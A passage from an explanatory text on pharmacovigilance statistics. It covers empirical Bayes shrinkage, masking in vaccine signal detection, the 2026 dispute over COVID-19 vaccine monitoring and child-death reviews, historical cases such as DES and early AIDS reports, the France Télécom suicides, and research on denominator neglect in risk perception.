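Small counts create another problem. The database has many thousands of pairs, and some will have one report where almost none were expected. Empirical Bayes methods deal with this by pulling each ratio towards 1, and pulling harder when there is less data. The analyst first calculates the number of reports that would be expected if the product and the event were unrelated, which is the product's total multiplied by the event's total and divided by all reports. For the tablet and liver failure, this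 is 2,000 × 530 ÷ 100,000, or 10.6. A simple version of the adjustment is then

shrunken ratio = (a + k) ÷ (E + k)

where E is the expected number and k sets the strength of the pull. If k is 2, the tablet's ratio falls only from 3.8 to 3.3. A pair with a single report and an expected number of 0.05 falls from 20 to 1.5. The version in common use combines two priors, one concentrated near a ratio of 1 and one much broader, and estimates their settings from all the pairs in the database.

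Analysts usually raise an alert only if the low end of the ratio's plausible range is above some threshold. The low end is the value that the true ratio has a 95% probability of exceeding. In the simple version, it is 2.5 for the tablet and 0.4 for the single report. Morris describes a threshold of 1, while the FDA has used 2, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms.

### How a popular product hides its own signal

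Both methods compare a product with the rest of the database. This comparison fails when a few similar products account for most of the reports, for example when vaccines A and B both cause myocarditis and most reports concern one or the other.

| Vaccine | All reports | Myocarditis reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| B | 400,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |

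Compared with the other vaccines, excluding A, B has a PRR of 5. When A is included, B's PRR is only 1.08, because A supplies nearly all the comparison reports. In the empirical Bayes calculation, the expected number of myocarditis reports for B is 1,916 and the observed number is 2,000, a ratio of 1.04. Statisticians call this effect masking. In Tribe (2026), *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*, the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris compares it to looking for a brake defect in red cars at a repair shop where almost every car is red.

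Masking can make an alert impossible, not just less likely. A product's ratio of observed to expected reports cannot exceed the total number of reports divided by the number that name the product. A product named in more than half the reports therefore cannot reach a ratio of 2, even if every report of the event names it. Vaccines A and B together account for 95% of the reports in this database. If they cause myocarditis equally often, neither can have a ratio above 1.06.

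Shrinkage contributes little to masking, because adding 2 to both numbers changes almost nothing when there are thousands of reports. Adjusting for year, the usual protection against changes in publicity, makes masking worse. The FDA adjusts its scores this way so that a surge of reports in 2021 does not look like an effect of the vaccines people received that year. But the adjustment removes the benefit of comparison with earlier years, when COVID-19 vaccines did not yet dominate the database.

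An analyst can reduce masking by leaving A out of the comparison when studying B. But the remaining 50,000 reports may be about very different people, such as young children having routine injections. The analyst must choose between a comparison group that shares the suspected harm and one that differs in age, health and publicity.

### The 2026 dispute over COVID-19 vaccines

In 2021, CDC's procedures called for screening VAERS reports with the PRR, while the FDA used empirical Bayes. By then, over 90% of reports involved COVID-19 vaccines, according to the statistician Kaiser Fung. *When statistical models fail* (Fung, 2026) discusses an investigation by David Willman, published in The BMJ in September 2026, which found that empirical Bayes produced no signals while the PRR produced them almost everywhere. According to a passage from the investigation reproduced in *Coverup* (Strom, 2026),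 "hundreds of types of adverse events" met the PRR criteria, including myocarditis, Bell's palsy and tinnitus.

The dispute had already reached the US Senate, where the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by the Republican Ron Johnson, held a hearing entitled "Unmasked" on 29 April 2026. One witness, Karl Jablonowski, states in his written testimony that he works for Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against many vaccines (Jablonowski, 2026). David Wiseman, a pharmacist and researcher, made the fullest statistical case. Wiseman (2025) discloses that he has been an expert witness or consultant in legal cases about COVID-19 vaccines. His interest in the outcome is a reason to check his claims, and several can be checked against the officials' own emails.

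Wiseman argues in his testimony, *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions* (2026), that the FDA knew about masking and had the means to correct it. In September 2021, the FDA's David Menschik objected to changes in a draft paper on vaccine safety. An earlier draft had explained that reports about COVID-19 vaccines could lower the scores, particularly if both mRNA vaccines were associated with the same event. Wiseman says the preprint kept a warning about masking but the version in a Lancet journal dropped it.

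A better method was also available, at least in outline. Ana Szarfman, an FDA doctor, and William DuMouchel, who developed the empirical Bayes method, proposed a newer version that uses regression to adjust for the effects of other products. The Daily Signal's *Senate Report* describes the subcommittee's finding that officials told Szarfman to "cease and desist". In 2022, she, DuMouchel and other researchers published an analysis in the journal *Drug Safety* that corrected for masking. Wiseman says that it uncovered hundreds of signals for COVID-19 vaccines and that the correction was available in software the FDA already used.

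Correcting for masking alone might well have brought an earlier warning about myocarditis after the Moderna vaccine, but the evidence for an earlier warning about Pfizer's depends on also lowering the threshold for an alert. By Wiseman's account, the researchers' corrected analysis showed a signal for Moderna around 18 February 2021, more than three months before officials announced one on 27 May. The corrected signal for Pfizer appeared around 28 May, a day after the announcement, and moved to 5 March only when the researchers also lowered the threshold. A lower threshold raises more false alarms among other conditions, and the researchers already knew the outcome of the year they were analysing.

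Narayan Nair, the FDA official who oversaw VAERS, gave the agencies' reasons in an October 2023 email. He said the FDA had been aware of masking before and during the pandemic and had discussed a new tool. Officials thought it "problematic to use a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for products under emergency authorisation, and kept the method they used for all vaccines. Nair expected masking to decrease as reports about other vaccines came in. He also wrote that developing a tool to compensate for the volume of COVID-19 reports would be beyond the FDA's capabilities.

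Caution about an untested tool is a fair reason not to rely on it alone, but a much weaker reason not to run it alongside the old one. A signal only prompts investigation, and staff could have checked the new tool against harms they already knew about. Calculating the PRR without the other COVID-19 vaccines didn't require a new tool. Wiseman reports that CDC did something close to this by comparing the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines as a group with non-COVID vaccines, but regarded its PRR work as "basically redundant" because of the FDA's analysis.

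That choice of comparison group probably explains much of the contradiction between the two methods. Fung attributes the empirical Bayes result partly to shrinkage, which has little effect on common reports, and partly to masking, which has a large effect. In the invented database, the same vaccine has a PRR of 5 or 1.08 depending on whether the other large vaccine is in the comparison. The FDA's method did produce signals for the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine, 163 by Wiseman's count. Far fewer Americans received that vaccine, so masking would be expected to affect it less.

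The hundreds of PRR signals are a poor guide to the number of harms. Fung points out that testing thousands of vaccine-event pairs will produce many false alarms by chance. For frequently reported events, an unsuitable comparison group is likely to be a bigger problem than chance. People reported events after COVID-19 vaccination amid far more publicity than events after the comparison vaccines, which went to younger people. That age difference alone could explain CDC's PRR signals for ischaemic stroke, which date from July 2022 at the latest. Wiseman cites those signals as a warning that officials ignored when they said in early 2023 that VAERS showed no excess of strokes. But the officials were responding to a concern about a newer booster, which the FDA did not authorise until 31 August 2022, so the signals cannot have concerned it.

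Senator Ron Johnson's office (2026) gives 27 November 2022 as the date of the first signal for strokes after that booster. The signal came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health systems that records diagnoses for over ten million people, whether or not anyone suspects a vaccine caused them. Petousis-Harris makes a similar point about myocarditis, which the FDA's algorithm missed but other analyses of VAERS and other monitoring systems found in 2021. The FDA added a warning to the labels that June. She concludes that one method's failure does not show that vaccine monitoring as a whole collapsed. She also thinks that if officials understood the algorithm's limitation and discouraged scientists from testing alternatives, their conduct "deserves serious scrutiny".

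Other critics objected to the investigation itself. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, complains that it amplifies an old claim of the anti-vaccine movement, and vaxopedia.org (2026), in *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers*, describes how widely opponents of vaccination shared it. They may be right about how people will use the article, but that doesn't change the fact that, because of masking, the FDA's ratio was very unlikely to detect a harm common to both mRNA vaccines.

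A fairer comparison would test both methods on events that the vaccines certainly cause and events that they could not cause, as Li and colleagues did for background rates. The PRR's signal for Bell's palsy would mean little if the method flagged sunburn and toothache just as readily; likewise, empirical Bayes's failure to flag other conditions would mean little if it also missed myocarditis.

### Reports of children's deaths

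On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told his staff in a memo that at least 10 children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination, according to Inside Medicine. The 10 were among 96 child deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024. He called the count of 10 conservative and said the true number was higher.

FDA safety staff completed their review of the 96 deaths a week later, but the review became public only in June 2026, when Senator Johnson attached it to a letter. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article highly critical of Prasad, describes the results. The reviewers read the available medical records, death certificates and autopsy reports, and graded each case on a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre.

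| Grade | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Unassessable | 27 |

"Probable" means another explanation is unlikely, and "possible" means the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also account for the death. One of the probable cases was a seven-year-old boy with no notable medical history who fell ill 12 days after his first Pfizer dose and died two days later. The autopsy found myocarditis, and laboratory tests found none of the viruses that commonly cause it. The other was a 13-year-old boy with myocarditis, whose death CDC pathologists had attributed to a bacterial infection. The FDA reviewers thought the bacteria might have grown after he died. In a case they graded as possible, a 13-year-old girl had severe heart inflammation and a parvovirus that can cause it.

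Prasad's figure of 10 is higher than the number of probable and possible cases combined, and counting every possible case as a death from the vaccine ignores the definition of "possible". *COVID Coverup*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Highland County Press, makes the same mistake when it says the reviewers found that several adolescents had apparently died from the vaccines. Inside Medicine reports that the staff put the number of deaths between zero and seven. That range fits the reports that the reviewers could judge, but 27 of the 96 lacked enough information to judge, and some deaths may never have reached VAERS, so seven is not an upper limit on the number of children the vaccines killed.

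Case review can also be wrong. In the albiglutide trial, investigators blamed the drug for the deaths of patients who had taken a placebo. Some children die of myocarditis every year without a recent vaccination, so even a clear autopsy does not show how many such deaths to expect after vaccination by coincidence. Independent evidence had already established that mRNA vaccines cause myocarditis, which strengthens the case that they caused a few of the reported deaths. The reviewers recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. They proposed no change in who should receive the vaccines and stated that they had not weighed benefits against risks, so their review does not support Prasad's suggestion that regulation may have harmed more children than it saved.

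Manufacturers had distributed 138 million doses of children's COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Divided by that number, seven deaths would be one per 20 million doses, and two deaths would be one per 69 million. The reviewers cautioned that distribution figures are not a true denominator. Some doses expire unused, and one child may receive several. If half the doses had been wasted and each vaccinated child had received two, 34.5 million children would have been vaccinated, and seven deaths would be about one per five million children. That would still be a very low risk, but it is four times the first figure, and neither calculation allows for missing reports.

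Studies with better denominators also suggest that deaths are very rare, but don't rule them out. CIDRAP cites a Korean study of 3.7 million adolescents that found 184 confirmed cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the lining around the heart) after the Pfizer vaccine and no deaths. By the rule of three, finding no deaths in a group that size gives an upper limit of about 0.8 deaths per million. Seven deaths among 34.5 million children would be 0.2 per million, which is below that limit.

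### Why fewer deaths than expected do not prove safety

The opposite mistake is to compare all 96 reports with the number of children who would have died anyway. Suppose that 30 million children were vaccinated and observed for 28 days each, and that children their age die at a rate of 20 per 100,000 a year. About 460 would die within the 28 days by coincidence. Even if all 96 reported deaths fell in that period, they would be only a fifth of the expected number. As with the four deaths in Israel's flu campaign, a count this far below the expected number suggests missing reports or a poor baseline.

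Morris suggests a way to see what such a comparison is worth. In the terms used here, his formula is

relative risk = (reports ÷ expected number) ÷ reporting fraction

| Share of deaths reported | Deaths implied by 96 reports | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 192 | 0.4 |
| 21% | 457 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 960 | 2.1 |

The reports are reassuring only if people reported more than about 21% of deaths. The law requires health workers to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination, but a doctor may not know that a teenager who died in a crash had been vaccinated three weeks earlier. Morris proposes giving the fraction of deaths reported a prior distribution and calculating the probability that the relative risk is above 1. As with the reports of campus assaults, that probability would depend heavily on the prior.

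The expected number is probably also too high, because people close to death tend to postpone vaccination. Morris cites studies in which vaccinated people appeared to be 50% less likely to die of any cause before the vaccine had time to protect them. If the same were true of these children, only 230 deaths would be expected, and the reports would be reassuring only if people had reported more than 42% of deaths.

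Even a complete count of deaths could not reliably reveal seven extra ones, because by the square-root rule a total of about 460 typically varies by about 21. A search for fatal myocarditis within two weeks of a dose would be more likely to reveal them, because the expected number of such deaths is close to zero.

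## When is a count informative without a denominator?

Some illnesses are so rare without a particular cause that a few cases can show that something is wrong before anyone knows how many people were at risk. If the baseline rate is close to zero, an analyst would expect few coincidental cases for any plausible number of people at risk, and so needs only an upper limit on the denominator.

Suppose five users of the sleeping tablet develop a condition that normally affects one person in ten million each year. If a million people took the tablet for a year, the expected number of cases is 0.1, and the probability of five or more is about 1 in 13 million. If the analyst has badly underestimated sales and ten million people took it, the probability is still only about 1 in 270. For a common illness, a much smaller error in the denominator could create or hide an excess of cases.

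### Eight cancers and five cases of pneumonia

In the late 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital saw eight women aged 15 to 22 with vaginal cancer, nearly all of a type that normally affects much older women. "None of us had heard of it in young people," the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. His remark is a rough baseline, even without a number, because the doctors knew roughly how many young patients they and their colleagues had seen, and that none had had this cancer.

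The eight cases showed that something had changed but not what. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) compared each patient with four healthy women born at the same hospital within a few days of her. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen prescribed to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with the patient. None of the 32 other mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the one mother who took it in each of those seven groups of five would have had a 1 in 5 chance of being the patient's mother. The probability of that happening in all seven groups would be (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125.

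The calculation does not need the number of women who took DES, because the healthy women's mothers show how common the drug was among comparable mothers. But earlier pregnancy loss was a possible confounder. Six of the eight patients' mothers had lost an earlier pregnancy, compared with five of the 32 others, and doctors gave DES to women with this history. Whatever caused the miscarriages might also have caused the cancers. The rough baseline is the best answer to this objection, since women had miscarriages long before DES existed and their daughters did not develop this cancer in noticeable numbers.

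Eight cases could not show a DES-exposed daughter's risk of this cancer, which later estimates put at about one in 1,000. Other harms were far more common but harder to detect. Robert Hoover and colleagues (2011), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that 33.3% of women exposed to DES before birth had experienced infertility by the age of 45, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women, or about 180 extra cases per 1,000 women. But a doctor who saw eight infertile women would have had no reason to suspect a drug, because infertility is common anyway.

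The first published report of AIDS, CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), described five young men treated for a rare lung infection at three Los Angeles hospitals over eight months. Two had died. The report gave no rate or number of people at risk, but it did give a baseline: in the United States, this pneumonia occurred almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems. An editorial note called all five men previously healthy, although one had had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, three years earlier.

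CDC also had an informal record of how often the disease occurred, because it was the only American supplier of pentamidine, an unlicensed drug for this pneumonia. A hospital with two cases could not know whether other hospitals had them too, but CDC received requests from the whole country. The employee who managed the drug's distribution had already alerted scientists to requests for similar patients in New York. The records also made it less likely that doctors had merely started to notice an old disease.

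The search for a cause needed baselines too. All five men were homosexual and used inhalant drugs, but the report did not include how many other homosexual men in Los Angeles used them, so readers could not tell whether this was unusual. All five had also recently had an active infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can temporarily weaken the immune system. The report compared this with an earlier survey in which 94% of homosexual men had antibodies to the virus, a sign of past infection, but only 7.4% had the virus in their urine. Active infection in all five was therefore surprising, but the virus was not the underlying cause. It often becomes active again when something else has damaged immunity.

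CDC then set up a task force, defined the condition and began to look for cases. In a note added in 1996, the task force's former head, James Curran, wrote that this surveillance quickly established that the syndrome was new and spreading. By 1983, before researchers had identified HIV, officials had used the pattern of cases to issue advice on sexual contact and blood donation, without needing to know anyone's individual risk.

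Observant doctors also discovered the harm done by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, but this is a weaker example of a count without a denominator. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote that about 1.5% of babies had congenital abnormalities, compared with almost 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He gave a baseline and a rate but no counts, so a reader could not tell whether "almost 20%" meant a few babies or a few dozen. The letter was alarming because the affected babies exposed to thalidomide each had several severe abnormalities, including limb bones that had failed to develop, while the 1.5% covered abnormalities of every kind. McBride ended by asking whether other doctors had seen similar babies.

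### Cases that show their own cause

A single case can sometimes establish a cause. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) describe four types of drug reaction for which they think a well-documented report needs no confirmation from a trial or epidemiological study.

| Type of reaction | Example | What connects it to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The drug forms a deposit in the body | Kidney stones made of indinavir, an HIV drug | Chemical analysis of the stone |
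| The injury has a specific place or pattern | Tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaked from a vein | The injury is where the drug was |
| A test can reproduce the damage | A skin reaction to sunlight in people taking carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug | A patch test with the drug and ultraviolet light |
| The product causes an infection | Sepsis after treatment with BCG, which contains live bacteria | The same organism is in the patient and the product |

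These reports do not need a measured baseline because the event could hardly occur without the drug. For example, only someone who has taken indinavir can have a kidney stone made of it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence is close to zero under every explanation except the drug.

Each type has its own sources of error, and checking for them helps rule out other causes in one patient, as a control group does in a study. A stone that contains only a little of a drug may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug later, so Aronson and Hauben accept only stones made mostly or entirely of the drug. An injury at an injection site may come from the needle or from an allergy to latex in the drug's packaging. A patch test needs comparison patches without the drug and without the light, because the drug may simply irritate the skin.

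Doctors more often rely on rechallenge, which means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Aronson and Hauben treat it as complementary evidence, separate from the four types. Rechallenge uses the patient's own experience as the baseline. If a woman has a headache on one day in ten without the sleeping tablet, and then has one on each of the three days she takes it, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. But she may get headaches because she expects them, so the test is stronger if she does not know whether she is taking the tablet or a placebo each day.

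Neither approach would help much with the forty deaths after the sleeping tablet. Doctors cannot repeat a fatal reaction, and a heart attack caused by the tablet may look the same as any other. If one patient had choked on the tablet, a doctor could identify the cause from that death alone. The rare clots after AstraZeneca vaccination were an intermediate case, because the patients' unusual antibodies suggested a mechanism but comparisons were still needed.

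A definitive report shows that a drug can cause a reaction, but Aronson and Hauben say that further studies are still needed to quantify the risk. A single stone made of indinavir proves that the drug can form stones, whether it does so in one patient in ten or one in 100,000.

### A normal suicide rate at France Télécom

In 2009, French newspapers reported a wave of suicides at France Télécom, the former state telephone company now called Orange. *The Independent* counted 24 since February 2008 among about 100,000 employees. That October, the statistician René Padieu argued in the newspaper *La Croix* that there was no wave. Twenty-four suicides in 19 months is about 15 a year per 100,000 employees, below the national rate of 19.6 per 100,000 people aged 20 to 60.

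The company's earlier totals supported him. It had 29 suicides in 2002 and 22 in 2003, according to The Independent, but only 12 in 2008. The workforce had been shrinking, so the rate fell by less than the count. The personnel director used the older totals to argue that the recent ones were normal. In a parliamentary question to the labour minister, *Question écrite n° 59193*, Faure objected that the company was blaming the deaths on employees' personal problems.

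Rocca's *Harcèlement moral institutionnel à France Télécom* gives a higher final count than Padieu's, with 35 suicides across 2008 and 2009, or 17.5 a year. Among 100,000 employees, that is still slightly below the national rate Padieu used. But Padieu's comparison group included unemployed people, and the sociologist François Vatin explained at a French Statistical Society debate that they have a much higher suicide rate than people with jobs (Les cafés de la statistique, *Suicides et société*, 2014). A baseline for employees should therefore be lower, though a mostly male workforce needs a higher one because men in France had almost three times the suicide rate of women.

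If the right baseline was 14.5 per 100,000 a year, the expected number of suicides at France Télécom over two years was 29, and the probability of 35 or more by chance is about 15%. This does not prove an excess, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected suicides runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the company's rate could have been anywhere from somewhat below the baseline to two-thirds above it.

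An average for the whole company could also hide harm to some employees. The restructuring that began in 2006 affected a quarter of them, according to *Reconnaissance du harcèlement moral institutionnel* (2025), a press release from the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court. If it doubled their risk of suicide and left everyone else's unchanged, the expected number of suicides would rise from 29 to about 36, almost exactly the number that occurred. But with a baseline of 17.5 per 100,000, 35 suicides would be expected without any harm, so we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

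Participants in the 2014 debate discussed a claim that France Télécom's rate of work-related suicide was four times that of employed people generally. One objection was that, if the company's total suicide rate was normal, its rate of suicide for personal reasons must have been remarkably low. This is a good reason to doubt the fourfold figure, which depends on classing suicides as either work-related or personal when most have several causes. But the objection does not show that work played no part, because the total was normal only compared with a population that may have been at higher risk. Padieu himself told the same meeting, in a discussion of police suicides, that failing to prove something exists does not prove it is absent.

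In *Les suicides liés au travail et au chômage* (Desprat, Baudelot and colleagues, 2021), the sociologist Christian Baudelot considers statistics on a single company too fragile to establish an excess or a deficit of suicides. He also thinks that work contributes to some suicides but is never the only cause.

Individual cases can be evidence of how the company treated its staff, which a suicide rate does not measure. Rabatel (2011), in *La levée progressive du tabou des responsabilités socio-professionnelles dans les suicides*, cites a manager who died in July 2009 and left a letter that blamed overwork and "management by terror". A year later, the company accepted his death as a work accident. Such a letter is weaker evidence of cause than a kidney stone made of a drug, because people may not fully understand their own reasons. Padieu also warned that the last blow often looks like the whole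 cause.

The criminal case concerned that treatment. The company had planned to cut about 20,000 jobs and move another 10,000 employees to different posts. In December 2019, a Paris court convicted the company and former executives of harassment. The three main defendants received a year in prison with eight months suspended, the maximum term at the time, according to Technologia (2020), a consultancy on working conditions. The company did not appeal, according to CGT FAPT's *Procès France Télécom/Orange* (2025), a trade union statement. In 2022, an appeal court upheld the convictions of the former chief executive, Didier Lombard, and his deputy but fully suspended their sentences. The Cour de cassation rejected the final appeals on 21 January 2025.

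The judges could convict the executives without deciding whether the company's suicide rate was unusual. French law defines this kind of harassment as repeated acts that are meant to worsen working conditions, or that do worsen them, in a way that could damage employees' rights, dignity, health or careers. The Cour de cassation held that a company policy can qualify if executives knowingly pursue it, and that prosecutors do not have to identify a particular victim. The convictions therefore do not establish that the policy raised the suicide rate or caused any particular death. Padieu's figures, even if his baseline was right, also did not show that the executives had treated their employees lawfully.

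### Total harm and Rose's paradox

The total matters more than the rate for some decisions, such as how many hospital beds to provide or how much money a compensation fund needs. If a harm almost never occurs without the product, as with the DES cancers, a complete count of cases is close to the number of people the product harmed.

For a common harm, the fund also needs a baseline. If forty users of the sleeping tablet died and 20 deaths were expected, the relative risk is 2 and the excess is 20. When the relative risk, r, is above 1, the excess makes up this share of the deaths among users:

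excess share = (r − 1) ÷ r

Here the excess is 20 of the 40 deaths, or one half, but nobody can tell which 20 patients would otherwise have lived. A fund might therefore pay each of the 40 families half the full amount. The excess may also understate the number of deaths to which the tablet contributed. If the tablet killed a patient in March who would otherwise have died that October, the yearly total would be the same with or without it.

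In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used Down's syndrome to show how a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In his figures, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore about half of those with the syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had about 20 times the risk but only about 13% of the affected babies, because few women gave birth at that age.

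The same can happen with a medicine. Suppose it causes five extra deaths a year per 100,000 healthy users and 100 per 100,000 users with lung disease. If a million healthy people and 20,000 lung patients take it, 50 of the extra deaths each year will be among the healthy users and 20 among the lung patients. A warning to lung patients could prevent at most 20 of these 70 deaths, even though the medicine adds 20 times as much risk for them.

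A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the "prevention paradox". A healthy user who gives up the tablet avoids a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, but she may reasonably accept that risk in return for better sleep. For the regulator, 50 deaths a year may still be too many if a safer tablet is available. Rose's argument shows why a regulator should not dismiss a harm just because the individual risk is small. It does not show that protecting everyone is better than protecting the people at highest risk, because that also depends on how much each measure costs and what people lose by it.

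### When past rates are too low

Denominators and baselines can also give false reassurance about rare disasters. Early in an epidemic, commentators often point out that the new disease has killed fewer people than household accidents such as falls from ladders. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo argue that these are different kinds of risk, because one infection can cause several more, unlike a fall from a ladder.

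If a type of household accident kills 400 people a year and the deaths are independent, the Poisson probability of 800 or more deaths next year by chance alone is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Last year's rate is therefore a good guide to next year's. But an epidemic that has killed 400 people may kill 800 within weeks.

Even a long record can mislead when the event is rare and severe. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and kills a million people when it does. It kills 10,000 people a year on average, but there is a 61% chance that 50 years of records will contain no deaths from it. By the rule of three, 50 years without the disaster rule out only annual probabilities much above 6%, and a 6% probability would mean an average of 60,000 deaths a year. An analyst who used the observed rate would estimate zero deaths a year when the true average is 10,000.

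Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years, each estimated to have killed at least 1,000 people. They found that the distribution of deaths has a very heavy tail, meaning the largest epidemics account for most of the deaths and even larger ones remain plausible. The tail is so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. The average of past epidemics is therefore an unreliable guide to future ones, because one new epidemic could kill more people than all the earlier ones combined.

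John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner replied in *Forecasting for COVID-19 Has Failed* that the 72 epidemics were a badly biased sample. Historians record the outbreaks that kill many people, while countless smaller ones leave no trace. Relying on such a sample resembles the Chinese robber fallacy, because both count the striking cases and leave out the rest.

Leaving out small outbreaks does not change how the largest ones compare with one another, so it has little effect on Cirillo and Taleb's conclusion about the tail. But it does affect estimates of the probability that a new outbreak will grow that large. A cluster of unusual pneumonia would call for drastic action at once if 72 out of 100 outbreaks grew large, but it would be much less alarming, though still worth investigating, if 72 out of 100,000 did.

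Ioannidis and his colleagues also stressed that drastic measures cause harm. A heavy tail justifies spending more on protection than the average of past years would, but it does not show how much more or which measures work. Early, cheap steps such as testing and contact tracing are easier to justify than closing schools for a year.

The growth of a count can help officials make decisions before anyone knows the denominator. If weekly deaths from a disease go from 10 to 20 to 40 and nothing slows its spread, they will keep doubling and exceed 40,000 a week ten weeks later. If they stay at about 40, that forecast is wrong. Comparing weekly counts in this way works only if doctors recognise and report a roughly constant share of the deaths. This is least likely in the first weeks of a new disease, when doctors are still learning to diagnose it.

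## How do people judge risk from counts and rates?

If readers learn that 40 of the 20,000 people who took the sleeping tablet died afterwards, they can work out the risk, but they may still judge the tablet by the 40 deaths. This is denominator neglect, the tendency to judge a risk by the number of events and give too little weight to the number of chances for them to occur. Psychologists have found it in many experiments, but the effect is less consistent than the best-known examples suggest, and some ways of presenting a risk produce the opposite error.

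### Jelly beans and death rates

In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) paid people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. For example, a small bowl might have one red bean in 10 and a large bowl seven in 100. People often chose the large bowl. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The results were similar but less extreme when drawing a red bean cost them $1.

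Mistakenly choosing a 7 in 100 chance over a 1 in 10 chance lowers average winnings by only three cents a draw. Lefèbvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, found that the bias disappeared once they removed the effects of question order and offered large enough rewards. They also found no bias when separate groups of people judged each option, and they doubt that the bias matters for policy.

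Inattention explains some of the errors. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* reports a survey of students and online workers in which 73.4% of those who passed a check that they were reading the instructions chose the option with the higher probability, compared with 61.5% of those who failed. More than a quarter of the attentive participants still chose the worse option.

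In a 1997 study, Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate the risk from well-known causes of death in two sessions a week apart, giving death rates per 100 people in one and per 10,000 in the other. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. But Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) point out in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* that participants saw the denominator only at the start of each session. Some may have forgotten it by the time they rated each cause.

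Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, stated the time period in every sentence, so that objection does not apply to their study. Their 48 Australian students rated 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25. In one session they read, for example, that 100 people die from cancer every day, and in the other that 36,500 die every year. The average rating was 14.5 for yearly figures and 13.2 for daily ones, and it was higher for the yearly figure for all 11 causes. But 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures on average.

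*Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision* (Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested how real statistics affected people's risk estimates in Japan in April 2023. Most respondents overestimated their risk of catching COVID-19 and of dying from it. Recent infection figures lowered their estimates when presented as percentages, but not when presented as the number of infections. Denominator neglect would predict this result, because the number of infections in a large country sounds alarming even when the percentage is small.

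### "20 out of 100" and "1 in 200"

The wording of a risk can change how people judge it, even when the number is the same. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk that psychiatric patients would harm someone after leaving hospital. In one comparison, 41% of the clinicians refused to discharge a patient when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

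A follow-up by Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), *Communicating violence risk*, had less clear results. They surveyed 226 clinical psychologists and found that stating risk as frequencies led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. This is a weak replication, since an effect that appears in only one subgroup could easily be due to chance.

Outside psychiatry, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports that people thought side effects more likely when they read frequencies instead of percentages, in three of four descriptions of medicines. Participants also rated their personal risk well above the figures they had just read. However, the stated risks for two of the medicines were 0.1% and 0.01%, and the answer scale allowed only whole percentages, so any answer above zero was an overestimate.

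The same risk can seem higher when it is written with a numerator of one. Pighin and colleagues asked 63 women at an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya with a malaria risk of either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1000". Each woman saw only one version. On a seven-point scale, those who saw "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average and their worry at 5.2, compared with 3.1 and 4.2 for those who saw "5 in 1000". This "1-in-X" effect is the reverse of denominator neglect, because people who ignored the denominators would rate five cases as worse than one.

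Pighin and colleagues then tested whether people were just reacting to smaller denominators. They found almost no difference between "3 in 48" and "10 in 160", or between "2 in 5" and "40 in 100", which suggests that the effect depends on the numerator being 1. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the effect, but showing them a picture of the affected and unaffected people seemed to. Average ratings on an 11-point scale were 7.4 for "1 in 10" and 5.6 for "10 in 100" without the picture, compared with 5.9 and 6.0 with it.

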